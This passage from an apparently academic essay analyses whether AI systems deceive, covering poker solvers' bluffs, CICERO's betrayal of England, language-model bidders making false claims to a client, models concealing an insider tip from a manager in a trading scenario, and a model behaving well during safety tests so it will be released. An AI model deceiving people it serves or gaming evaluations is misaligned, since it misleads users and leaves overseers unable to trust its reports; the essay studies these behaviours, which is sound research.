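This happens because Ward and colleagues require strategies to be deterministic. A player who wants to randomise gets a private random number and acts on it, so each action looks like a considered response. We could instead apply the belief test to B's whole strategy. B calls half the time, which B would not do after seeing either hand, so B would have no belief about the hand and neither bet could deceive. That removes the odd result, but it makes it impossible to deceive anyone who responds to bets at random, including someone who has just lost a pot to a bluff. Tests like these work well in the war game, where both players have a definite best action, but a probability would describe B's view of the hand better than a belief that is either present or absent.

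### The stored strategy and the solver that made it

In causal games, a player's intentions and beliefs depend on how the player would act if things were different. To apply this to a program, we first have to decide what counts as the player.

Suppose B can see A's card. B will call every weak bet and fold to every strong one. If A is a stored table of probabilities, it keeps betting half of its weak hands and loses 2 chips each time, which brings its average down to 0.5. A player who stopped bluffing would average 1. If we run the solver again on the changed game, its new strategy doesn't bluff, because weak bets always lose.

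Hammond and colleagues call these two kinds of change pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention happens before the players choose their strategies, so they can adapt to it, while a post-policy intervention happens too late for that. *Discovering Agents* illustrates the difference with a mouse that looks for cheese on a small icy grid. If experimenters move the cheese for every trial, the mouse learns to go the other way. If they move it in a single trial, after the mouse has finished learning from earlier ones, it cannot adjust. A solver's training is like the repeated trials, and a hand against Loeliger is like the single trial.

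On this basis, *Discovering Agents* concludes that a trained policy is usually not an agent, but that the policy together with its training process is. It makes the same point about thermostats. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. If its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. On this view, much of the purpose in simple systems belongs to the process that created them.

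The answer also depends on what we include in the model. If we model only the stored strategy table and its opponent, changing the game doesn't change the table's bets, and the method in *Discovering Agents* would class A's bet as a chance event, like the deal. If we also include the training, the method would class the same bet as a decision. In this sense, a stored strategy therefore has no intentions of its own, and any intention behind its bluffs belongs to the training process, which finished before the game began.

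Pluribus is an intermediate case because it adds a search during play to its stored blueprint. The search responds to the cards and bets in the current hand, and would respond to new payoffs if somebody entered them, but it wouldn't adjust if Loeliger started folding to every bet.

Running the solver again is also a less straightforward test of intention than it seems. If we change the betting game so that A, after checking a weak hand, still gets the pot half of the time, as often as a bluff would have won it, the solver retrains A's opponent as well as A. We need each player to adapt only to the changes it can see, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends Hammond and colleagues' distinction to such cases.

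| Who adapts to the change | A bluffs with | B calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither player | 50% of weak hands | 50% of bets |
| Only A | No weak hands | 50% of bets |
| Both players | 50% of weak hands | 25% of bets |

When only A adapts, A stops bluffing, since a check with a weak hand now earns 1 chip and a bet earns 0. When both adapt, A bluffs as often as before, because A's equilibrium bluffing rate is the one that makes B indifferent between calling and folding. That rate depends on B's payoffs after a bet, which haven't changed. B instead calls less often, so that a bluff is also worth 1 chip.

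So if an experimenter offered a solver the winnings of a bluff for free, retrained it and saw the same bluffing rate, they might wrongly conclude that it had never bluffed for the money. To run the behavioural test properly, they would have to retrain A alone, against B's old strategy.

### What a learned bluff is for

The functional account depends on why a behaviour exists, so we can apply it to a solver by examining its training, without having to imagine a different game. In animals, Artiga and Paternotte trace a behaviour's function to natural selection.

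Learning may do just as well. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) treats evolution, learning and choice as processes of one kind, in which the consequences of behaviour change the rules that produced it. Regret updates fit this description. In the betting game, the total for betting a weak hand rises in rounds when B folds to more than half of all bets and falls when B calls more than half. The final strategy includes bluffs because B's folds raised this total.

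But the solver can learn to bluff from folds that never happened. In rounds 4 to 6 of the training run, A never bluffed, yet its total for bluffing rose because the solver works out what each action would have earned, including actions it isn't using. A started bluffing again in round 7 because of folds that its bluffs would have caused. A firefly's lure spreads only by catching actual males, so in this respect the solver is more like an engineer who calculates that a part will work and then builds it. Artiga and Paternotte do allow that something can have a function it has never performed, since an unused screwdriver is still for driving screws. But they derive such functions from a designer's intention, and Brown and Sandholm didn't design any particular bluff. Programs that learn only from the actions they take, such as the deep Q-network that Začiragić and colleagues trained, are a closer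 match to natural selection, since their bluffs persist because earlier bluffs worked.

A bluff functions to mislead if B's folds depend on being unable to tell weak bets from strong ones. The regret total doesn't depend on why B folds, but that doesn't show that the bluff's function is only to cause folds. Natural selection doesn't depend on why a male Photinus approaches either, and the flash still functions to mislead because it works only on males that can't tell it from the flash of a female of their own species.

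Whether a bluff has the function of misleading depends on the opponent the program trained against. Suppose program A trains against an opponent that folds to three bets in four at random and never learns. A will come to bluff with every weak hand, but these bluffs don't work by misleading anyone, since the opponent would fold just as often whatever a bet indicated about A's hand. In self-play, the opponent, B, folds because it learned to do so in rounds when every bet came with a strong hand. A's bluff exploits that link between betting and strength, so it pays partly because it misleads B. Two programs could therefore make identical bluffs with different functions, and we could tell the functions apart only by knowing how each program was trained.

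The victim during this training is another part of the same program, with no evident beliefs. One account of misinformation that Artiga and Paternotte consider covers this case. On that account, a state is misinformative if it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce it in certain circumstances, and those circumstances are absent. B's disposition to fold exists because folding saves chips against strong hands. When B folds to a weak hand, those circumstances are absent, so B is misinformed in this thin sense without having a mind.

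In equilibrium a bluff earns the same as a check, just as harmless snakes with warning colours may do no better than plain ones once the proportions of the two have settled. This tie caused trouble for Definition 6 but matters little for Artiga and Paternotte's account, which depends on whether a trait's effect explains why the trait has recently persisted. If A bluffed less often, B would fold more and a bluff would earn more than a check. B's folds therefore keep A's bluffs at their present rate despite the tie.

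Shea and colleagues describe a mating game with the same structure. A quarter of the males are of high quality. High-quality males always send a costly signal, and low-quality males send it a third of the time. Females accept half of the males who signal and none of the others. Accepting a high-quality male is worth 2 to the female, accepting a low-quality one is worth 0, and refusing is worth 1. Half of the signals she sees come from each kind, so she does equally well by accepting or refusing. The signal costs a low-quality male ½, mating is worth 2 to him and not mating is worth 1, so by signalling he averages

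½ × 2 + ½ × 1 − ½ = 1,

which is what he gets by staying silent. He gains nothing by bluffing, yet Shea and colleagues call it genuine deception when the female accepts him, and attempted deception when she doesn't.

Their reasoning doesn't extend to poker. They call the signal false because its content is "high quality". It has that content because high-quality mating is the only case in which the signal leaves both sides better off than they would be without signals. In the betting game the two players' results always add up to 2, so no bet can leave both better off, and by this method a bet has no content that could be false. Skyrms and Barrett's account of meaning had the same problem.

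A mixture of honesty and bluffing can also arise in two ways. In Számadó's (2017) model of animals that signal their strength before a fight, from *When honesty and cheating pay off*, either a fixed share of the weak animals always cheats or every weak animal cheats with some probability. A solver has elements of both. In most of the early rounds of the training run, A bluffed with every weak hand or with none, like an animal that always cheats or one that never does. Averaging the rounds produces a single player who bluffs with some probability.

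Számadó was responding to other researchers' simulations, in which no mixture of honest and cheating signallers evolved. Such mixtures did evolve in his own simulations, more readily when the population began with a few strategies than with a random assortment. The betting game has only one equilibrium, and regret minimization approaches an equilibrium from any starting point in a two-player zero-sum game. In an animal contest, where a fight can leave both sides worse off, the starting strategies have more influence on whether bluffing appears.

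McWhirter, whose view Artiga and Paternotte discuss, holds that a signal is deceptive only if the sender uses it differently from the average member of the population. If everyone uses a signal in the same misleading way, receivers have learned what to expect and nobody is misusing it. When a solver trains against copies of itself, every player bluffs in the same way, so on this account its bluffs would deceive nobody. Artiga and Paternotte reply that this ignores where the behaviour came from. They count the scorpion flies' imitation of females as deception, even though some of the males it fools may imitate females too.

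The disagreement matters in practice once the program leaves training. On McWhirter's view, Pluribus would deceive professionals only if it used a given bet as a bluff more often than they do, so the same play could be deceptive at one table and not at another. On the functional account, the bluff acquires its function in training, and play at the table determines only whether it succeeds. It succeeds if an opponent such as Loeliger folds because he is mistaken about the cards.

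## Agents that do model their opponents, and how to tell

An equilibrium solver plays the same way against everyone. Some other programs estimate how a particular opponent plays, and a few predict what that opponent will conclude from the program's actions. There are more grounds for applying the intentional definition to these programs. Language models can also generate explanations of their actions, but it is hard to know whether those explanations match the models' computations.

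### Estimating an opponent's strategy

In an older approach to poker, the program tries to learn its opponent's habits. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) describes a program that samples 1,000 possible strategies for the opponent and revises the probability of each after every hand. If the players show their cards, the program can compare the opponent's bets with the cards the opponent held. If someone folds, it has to consider every hand the opponent might have held. It then chooses a good reply to the strategies that now seem likely.

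The same method works in the betting game. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be a player who calls a quarter of all bets or one who calls three quarters. If B folds to three bets in a row, the probability that B is the cautious player rises to

0.75³ / (0.75³ + 0.25³) = 27/28,

or 96 per cent. A should now expect B to call about 27 per cent of bets. A bluff is therefore worth about 0.93 chips, and A should bluff with every weak hand.

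This A has a definite reason to bluff, unlike the equilibrium player, for whom bluffing and checking earn the same. But A models only B's actions, not B's beliefs.

Southey and colleagues wrote a Texas hold'em program that came a little closer to modelling beliefs. It described each possible opponent with ten numbers, five for how the opponent plays and five for how the opponent expects the program to play. But they assumed that an opponent's strategy never changes, so changing those expectations would not have helped the program. They put off the problem of deceiving opponents who learn, which they considered difficult even in very small games.

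### A buyer who plans around the seller's inference

Schulz, Alon and colleagues (2023) studied that problem in a game between a buyer and a seller in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*. The fuller version is Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*.

The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining its value minus the distance walked. The seller sees this choice and knows both distances, but doesn't know how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one, gaining its value minus the price. The two values add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices.

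Each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level less sophisticated.

| Level | Agent | How it reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | Buyer | Takes the better fruit at each stage and ignores the seller |
| 0 | Seller | Infers the buyer's tastes from the first choice |
| 1 | Buyer | Chooses the first fruit with the seller's inference in mind |
| 2 | Seller | Allows for the possibility that the first choice was a trick |
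| 3 | Buyer | Plans around the seller's suspicion |

The level 1 buyer values each possible first choice as

gain now + expected gain at the prices that the choice will lead to.

The buyer predicts the seller's prices by simulating a level 0 seller. For each possible choice, the buyer works out what that seller would conclude about the buyer's tastes and which prices it would then set.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. These numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the random choices that buyers occasionally make in the model.

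| First choice | Gain now | Later price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange | 0.5 | About 9 | About 0.5 | About 1 |
| Apple | −0.5 | About 5 | About 4.5 | About 4 |

If the buyer walks 9 steps for the orange, the seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer and charges accordingly. If the buyer takes the nearby apple, the seller can infer only that the apple is worth at least 1, so it prices both fruits at about 5. The level 1 buyer therefore takes an apple it values little so that the seller will charge less for the orange.

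This deception is clearer than any bluff in the betting game. The seller has ruled out the apple's true value, whereas B still gives a weak hand a probability of 1/3. The buyer also chose the apple because of what the seller would infer from it. If we guaranteed the buyer a cheap orange, it would walk to the orange first. The buyer's calculation includes the seller's mistake, so the buyer meets both the causal-game definition and Thormann's.

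Nobody rewarded the buyer for misleading the seller. Alon and colleagues argue that the buyer deceives because it has a model of the seller and their interests are opposed, and that the model alone wouldn't produce deception.

The level 2 seller predicts that a level 1 buyer will take a very close apple whatever its tastes, so it ignores that choice and prices the fruits equally. It treats a long walk as strong evidence of what the buyer prefers, because few buyers would make one as a trick. The level 3 buyer can therefore manage only small deceptions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. In this game, at least, most of the benefit of modelling the other agent comes from the first step.

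Games with secret teams require similar reasoning. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) explains that before making a revealing move, a player must consider whether the others know what it has seen. The paper's deceiving agents consider what other players believe about the agents' own beliefs, but not any further levels of belief.

Modelling others can also create false beliefs that nobody intended. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulations in which agents that expected too much cunning mistook honest partners for deceptive ones and did worse as a result.

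### CICERO's promise to England

Alon and colleagues built their buyer, so they knew what it computed. The evidence is less direct for CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy. The game's seven players each represent a European power and negotiate in private messages, which CICERO writes in ordinary English. Meta tried to make CICERO largely honest.

In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO didn't simply change its mind, because it made the promise to England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

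A Diplomacy player can promise one move and make another, so we can compare its words with its actions. We can't do this with a poker bet, which is both the signal and the action. CICERO also produces a record of its plans. As Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) explain in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the program first chooses a set of moves and then generates messages based on them. We could therefore check whether the message to England matched the moves CICERO was planning at the time.

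Park and colleagues rely on the order of the messages, which shows that CICERO had discussed the attack before it reassured England, but not that the attack was still its plan when it did so. It might have dropped the attack and later returned to it, or it might have been misleading Germany. CICERO's planned moves at that moment would show whether the attack was still its plan, but not why it sent the message. It may have predicted that England would leave the sea undefended, or it may have produced the kind of reassurance human players usually give a neighbour. We could test this by checking whether CICERO would send the same message if England had no way of defending the sea.

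Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments by comparing players' promised moves with their actual moves. They acknowledge that a broken commitment does not always show an intention to deceive. For example, Germany might promise England a move to Sweden, then send the unit to Denmark to defend against France and forget to tell England. The researchers still count this as deception because England may act on the promise, so their measure is behavioural.

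Researchers ran two dozen games between CICERO and people. CICERO won nearly all of them, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO to measure how much messages helped. The best form of messaging added 0.2 supply centres, the territories that count as points, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These results cast doubt on Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped CICERO win the game in which it betrayed England, although people may be easier to influence than copies of CICERO.

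### Bidding agents and their stated reasons

Researchers can ask a language model why it did something. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses such answers to argue that bidding agents deceive deliberately.

In their game, two language models compete for a contract. Each has a private profile and makes a case to a client, played by GPT-4o, which sees only what the bidders say. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can truthfully claim to meet every requirement. Another copy of GPT-4o compares the bidders' statements with their profiles and counts the false claims.

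After a session, a bidder reflects on the result and rewrites its own instructions, but the model doesn't change. The table shows the results before and after one such revision when the instructions didn't mention deception. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim | Bids won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% | 6% → 48% |
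| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% | 4% → 36% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% | 10% → 40% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% | 2% → 32% |

The bidders misrepresented themselves in most sessions from the start, so reflection mainly spread the false claims over more turns. It's harder to say how much the extra falsehoods helped. The "before" figures match those from a version of the game in which each bidder makes one proposal. There, neither bidder won more than 12 per cent of the time, although the client had instructions to name one of them the winner. The bidders may also have improved their pitches in honest ways.

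Ying and colleagues define deception as intentionally misleading others, but their count of false claims doesn't measure intention. To test for it, they examined the written reflections of three models in ten scenarios with instructions that allowed deception. They sorted the reflections by whether the agent chose to deceive, enhanced an existing deception or stopped deceiving. After reflection without further guidance, Gemini chose deception in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. They conclude that the falsehoods were deliberate and not hallucinations.

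They also asked the agents whether they had deceived anyone. The agents admitted every deception the auditor had found, except when their guidance had encouraged them to deceive. In that case, Gemini recognised 67 per cent of its deceptions and Qwen 70 per cent. Some agents admitted a deception but defended it. Kimi, for example, called its misleading statements "bluffing" and said this was standard practice in bargaining.

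The guidance makes these reflections hard to interpret. An agent whose instructions recommend deception may write that it will deceive because that is the expected answer. What an agent writes may also differ from what it does. Ying and colleagues gave some agents guidance not to lie, and Qwen then wrote about stopping deception in 90 per cent of its reflections. Yet Gemini and Kimi, under the same guidance, made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided reflection. Ying and colleagues describe this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the figure as a count of false claims.

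Unlike an ordinary excuse, a reflection can affect what happens next. If an agent writes "promise a faster delivery" into its new instructions, that sentence becomes part of the input for its next bid. Researchers could delete the sentence and see whether the promise disappears. Without such a test, they can't tell whether the stated intention caused the bid.

### Four mistakes in reading a model's answers

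Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer deceit from a language model's output:

- *Deferred commitment* is treating a later report of a choice, or of the reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier.
- *Selection misattribution* is treating the answer a model gave as the answer it preferred.
- *Utility misattribution* is treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to it.
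- *Emergence misattribution* is treating deceptive behaviour in a new setting as evidence that the model devised the strategy itself.

He tested for each of them in two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and a separate step selects one. When the weights are public, researchers can read these probabilities before the selection step.

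In a guessing game, the prompt instructed the model to choose one of ten listed options secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov's program filled in that reply, so the model was in the same state in every run and couldn't have made different secret choices. Yet when later asked for its choice, it gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. So the models could keep track of a secret choice when given one, but they also reported choices they had never made.

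Their explanations were no more reliable. Once a model had named an option, it gave reasons for choosing it. A bidder's account of its own lie is therefore weak evidence of what caused the lie. The model writes the account after reading the bid and the question, and can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part.

Shkolnikov next asked the models to count entries in an equipment log. Where the selection step could pick the false answer, about one answer in five was false, even when the model had given the truth a higher probability. Such an answer resembles a lie but comes from random selection, like the coin-tossing system's false reports.

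### Whether the recipient's knowledge changes the answer

A deceiver should have less reason to lie to someone who already knows the truth, or when the lie would bring no benefit. Shkolnikov tested both conditions in a stock-trading story borrowed from earlier research. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that learns about a merger before the public does and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had received non-public information before the announcement, and the truthful answer is yes.

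In one version, Amy knew only what Alpha reported. In the other, she had already seen the message containing the tip. The report didn't affect Alpha's profits in either version. The table shows how much more strongly each model preferred to conceal the tip when Amy didn't know about it.

| | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 33 points | 13 points |
| Positively framed questions | 59 points | 25 points |
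| Negatively framed questions | 8 points | 1 point |

A negatively framed question might ask whether the merger was unknown to Alpha until the announcement, so that answering "yes" conceals the tip. The effect nearly disappeared for these questions, especially in Qwen, although an agent trying to mislead Amy should take into account what she knows however she phrases the question.

A simpler explanation may also be that the sentence about what Amy knows repeats that Alpha heard about the merger before the public did, and this reminder alone might make a truthful "yes" more likely. Shkolnikov's follow-up, which used more closely matched descriptions of Amy's knowledge, was inconclusive. The main experiment therefore shows that the information about Amy affects the answer, but not that the models represent what she will believe.

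The test of whether the models lied for gain was also inconclusive. Shkolnikov varied whether concealing the tip would preserve Alpha's profits or forfeit them, but the models did not reliably answer check questions about which outcome would follow. In an exploratory comparison, he told Alpha to maximise returns. This increased the preference for concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealing preserved the profits, and by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. In the latter case, the instruction should have made concealment less attractive.

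Shkolnikov also tested where the strategy of concealment came from by comparing prompts that only gave Alpha a motive for hiding the tip with prompts that also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The added instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. This result bears on who devised the deception, but an agent that follows someone else's plan to mislead can still be deceiving.

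The level 1 buyer passes the test about the recipient's knowledge by design. If the seller couldn't see the first choice, the buyer would gain nothing by taking the apple and would take the orange first. A stored poker strategy fails the test because it keeps bluffing even when the opponent can see its cards, but solving the game again with those cards visible removes the bluffs.

### Beliefs and goals in language models

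In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda propose a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe something, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for acts chosen because of their effect on another's mind, such as a poker player's bluff to make an opponent fold.

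They argue that we can't describe this kind of deception without mentioning beliefs and goals. Consider a model that behaves well during a safety test so that its developers will release it. To call this a strategy, we have to say that the model believes it is being tested and has the goal of being released. A purely behavioural account could describe the model acting differently in tests, but it wouldn't explain why.

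Park and colleagues could reply that regulators need only the behavioural account. Smith and colleagues agree that this account is enough for some problems. For example, developers can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users and train it to do so less. But a system that deceives strategically may detect that it is being measured and behave well during the test, so Smith and colleagues think developers also need a way to detect the intention to deceive.

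If we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can often infer what it believes, because beliefs, goals and actions depend on one another. We can usually guess what a dog wants, but it's unclear what goals a language model has, if any, so its actions could fit many combinations of beliefs and goals.

Its beliefs are also unstable. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case Gemini was sincerely mistaken, like Mary with the wrong date on her phone. By contrast, when prompts from an honesty test gave Gemini an implausible role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House, it nearly always dropped the role once told it could stop.

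Role-play also makes Shkolnikov's trading results harder to interpret. A model that writes Alpha's lie to Amy may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be writing dialogue for a dishonest character, as a novelist does. Amy's knowledge would affect what the model writes in either case, because a competent novelist would also make the character lie less to someone who knows the truth.

In another example, a user told Gemma 3 that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then often explained that it had done so to obstruct the user, which would have defeated any attempt to make the user believe the answer. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to refuse while obeying the request for a letter, though they allow that it may have wanted to deceive and been bad at it.

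Deception may be easier to detect in agents that act as well as talk, because their actions may contradict what they say. Written reasoning can also help when a model openly states a plan to deceive. But a detector tested only on stated plans may fail when a model deceives without writing its plan down.

Looking inside the program may not help either, because consistently deceptive behaviour need not have a consistent internal cause. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one through a separate search for the best move, without any internal state that represents "discovered attack". Pluribus also searches for its moves, so its bluffs may follow a recognisable pattern even if nothing inside the program marks a bet as a bluff.
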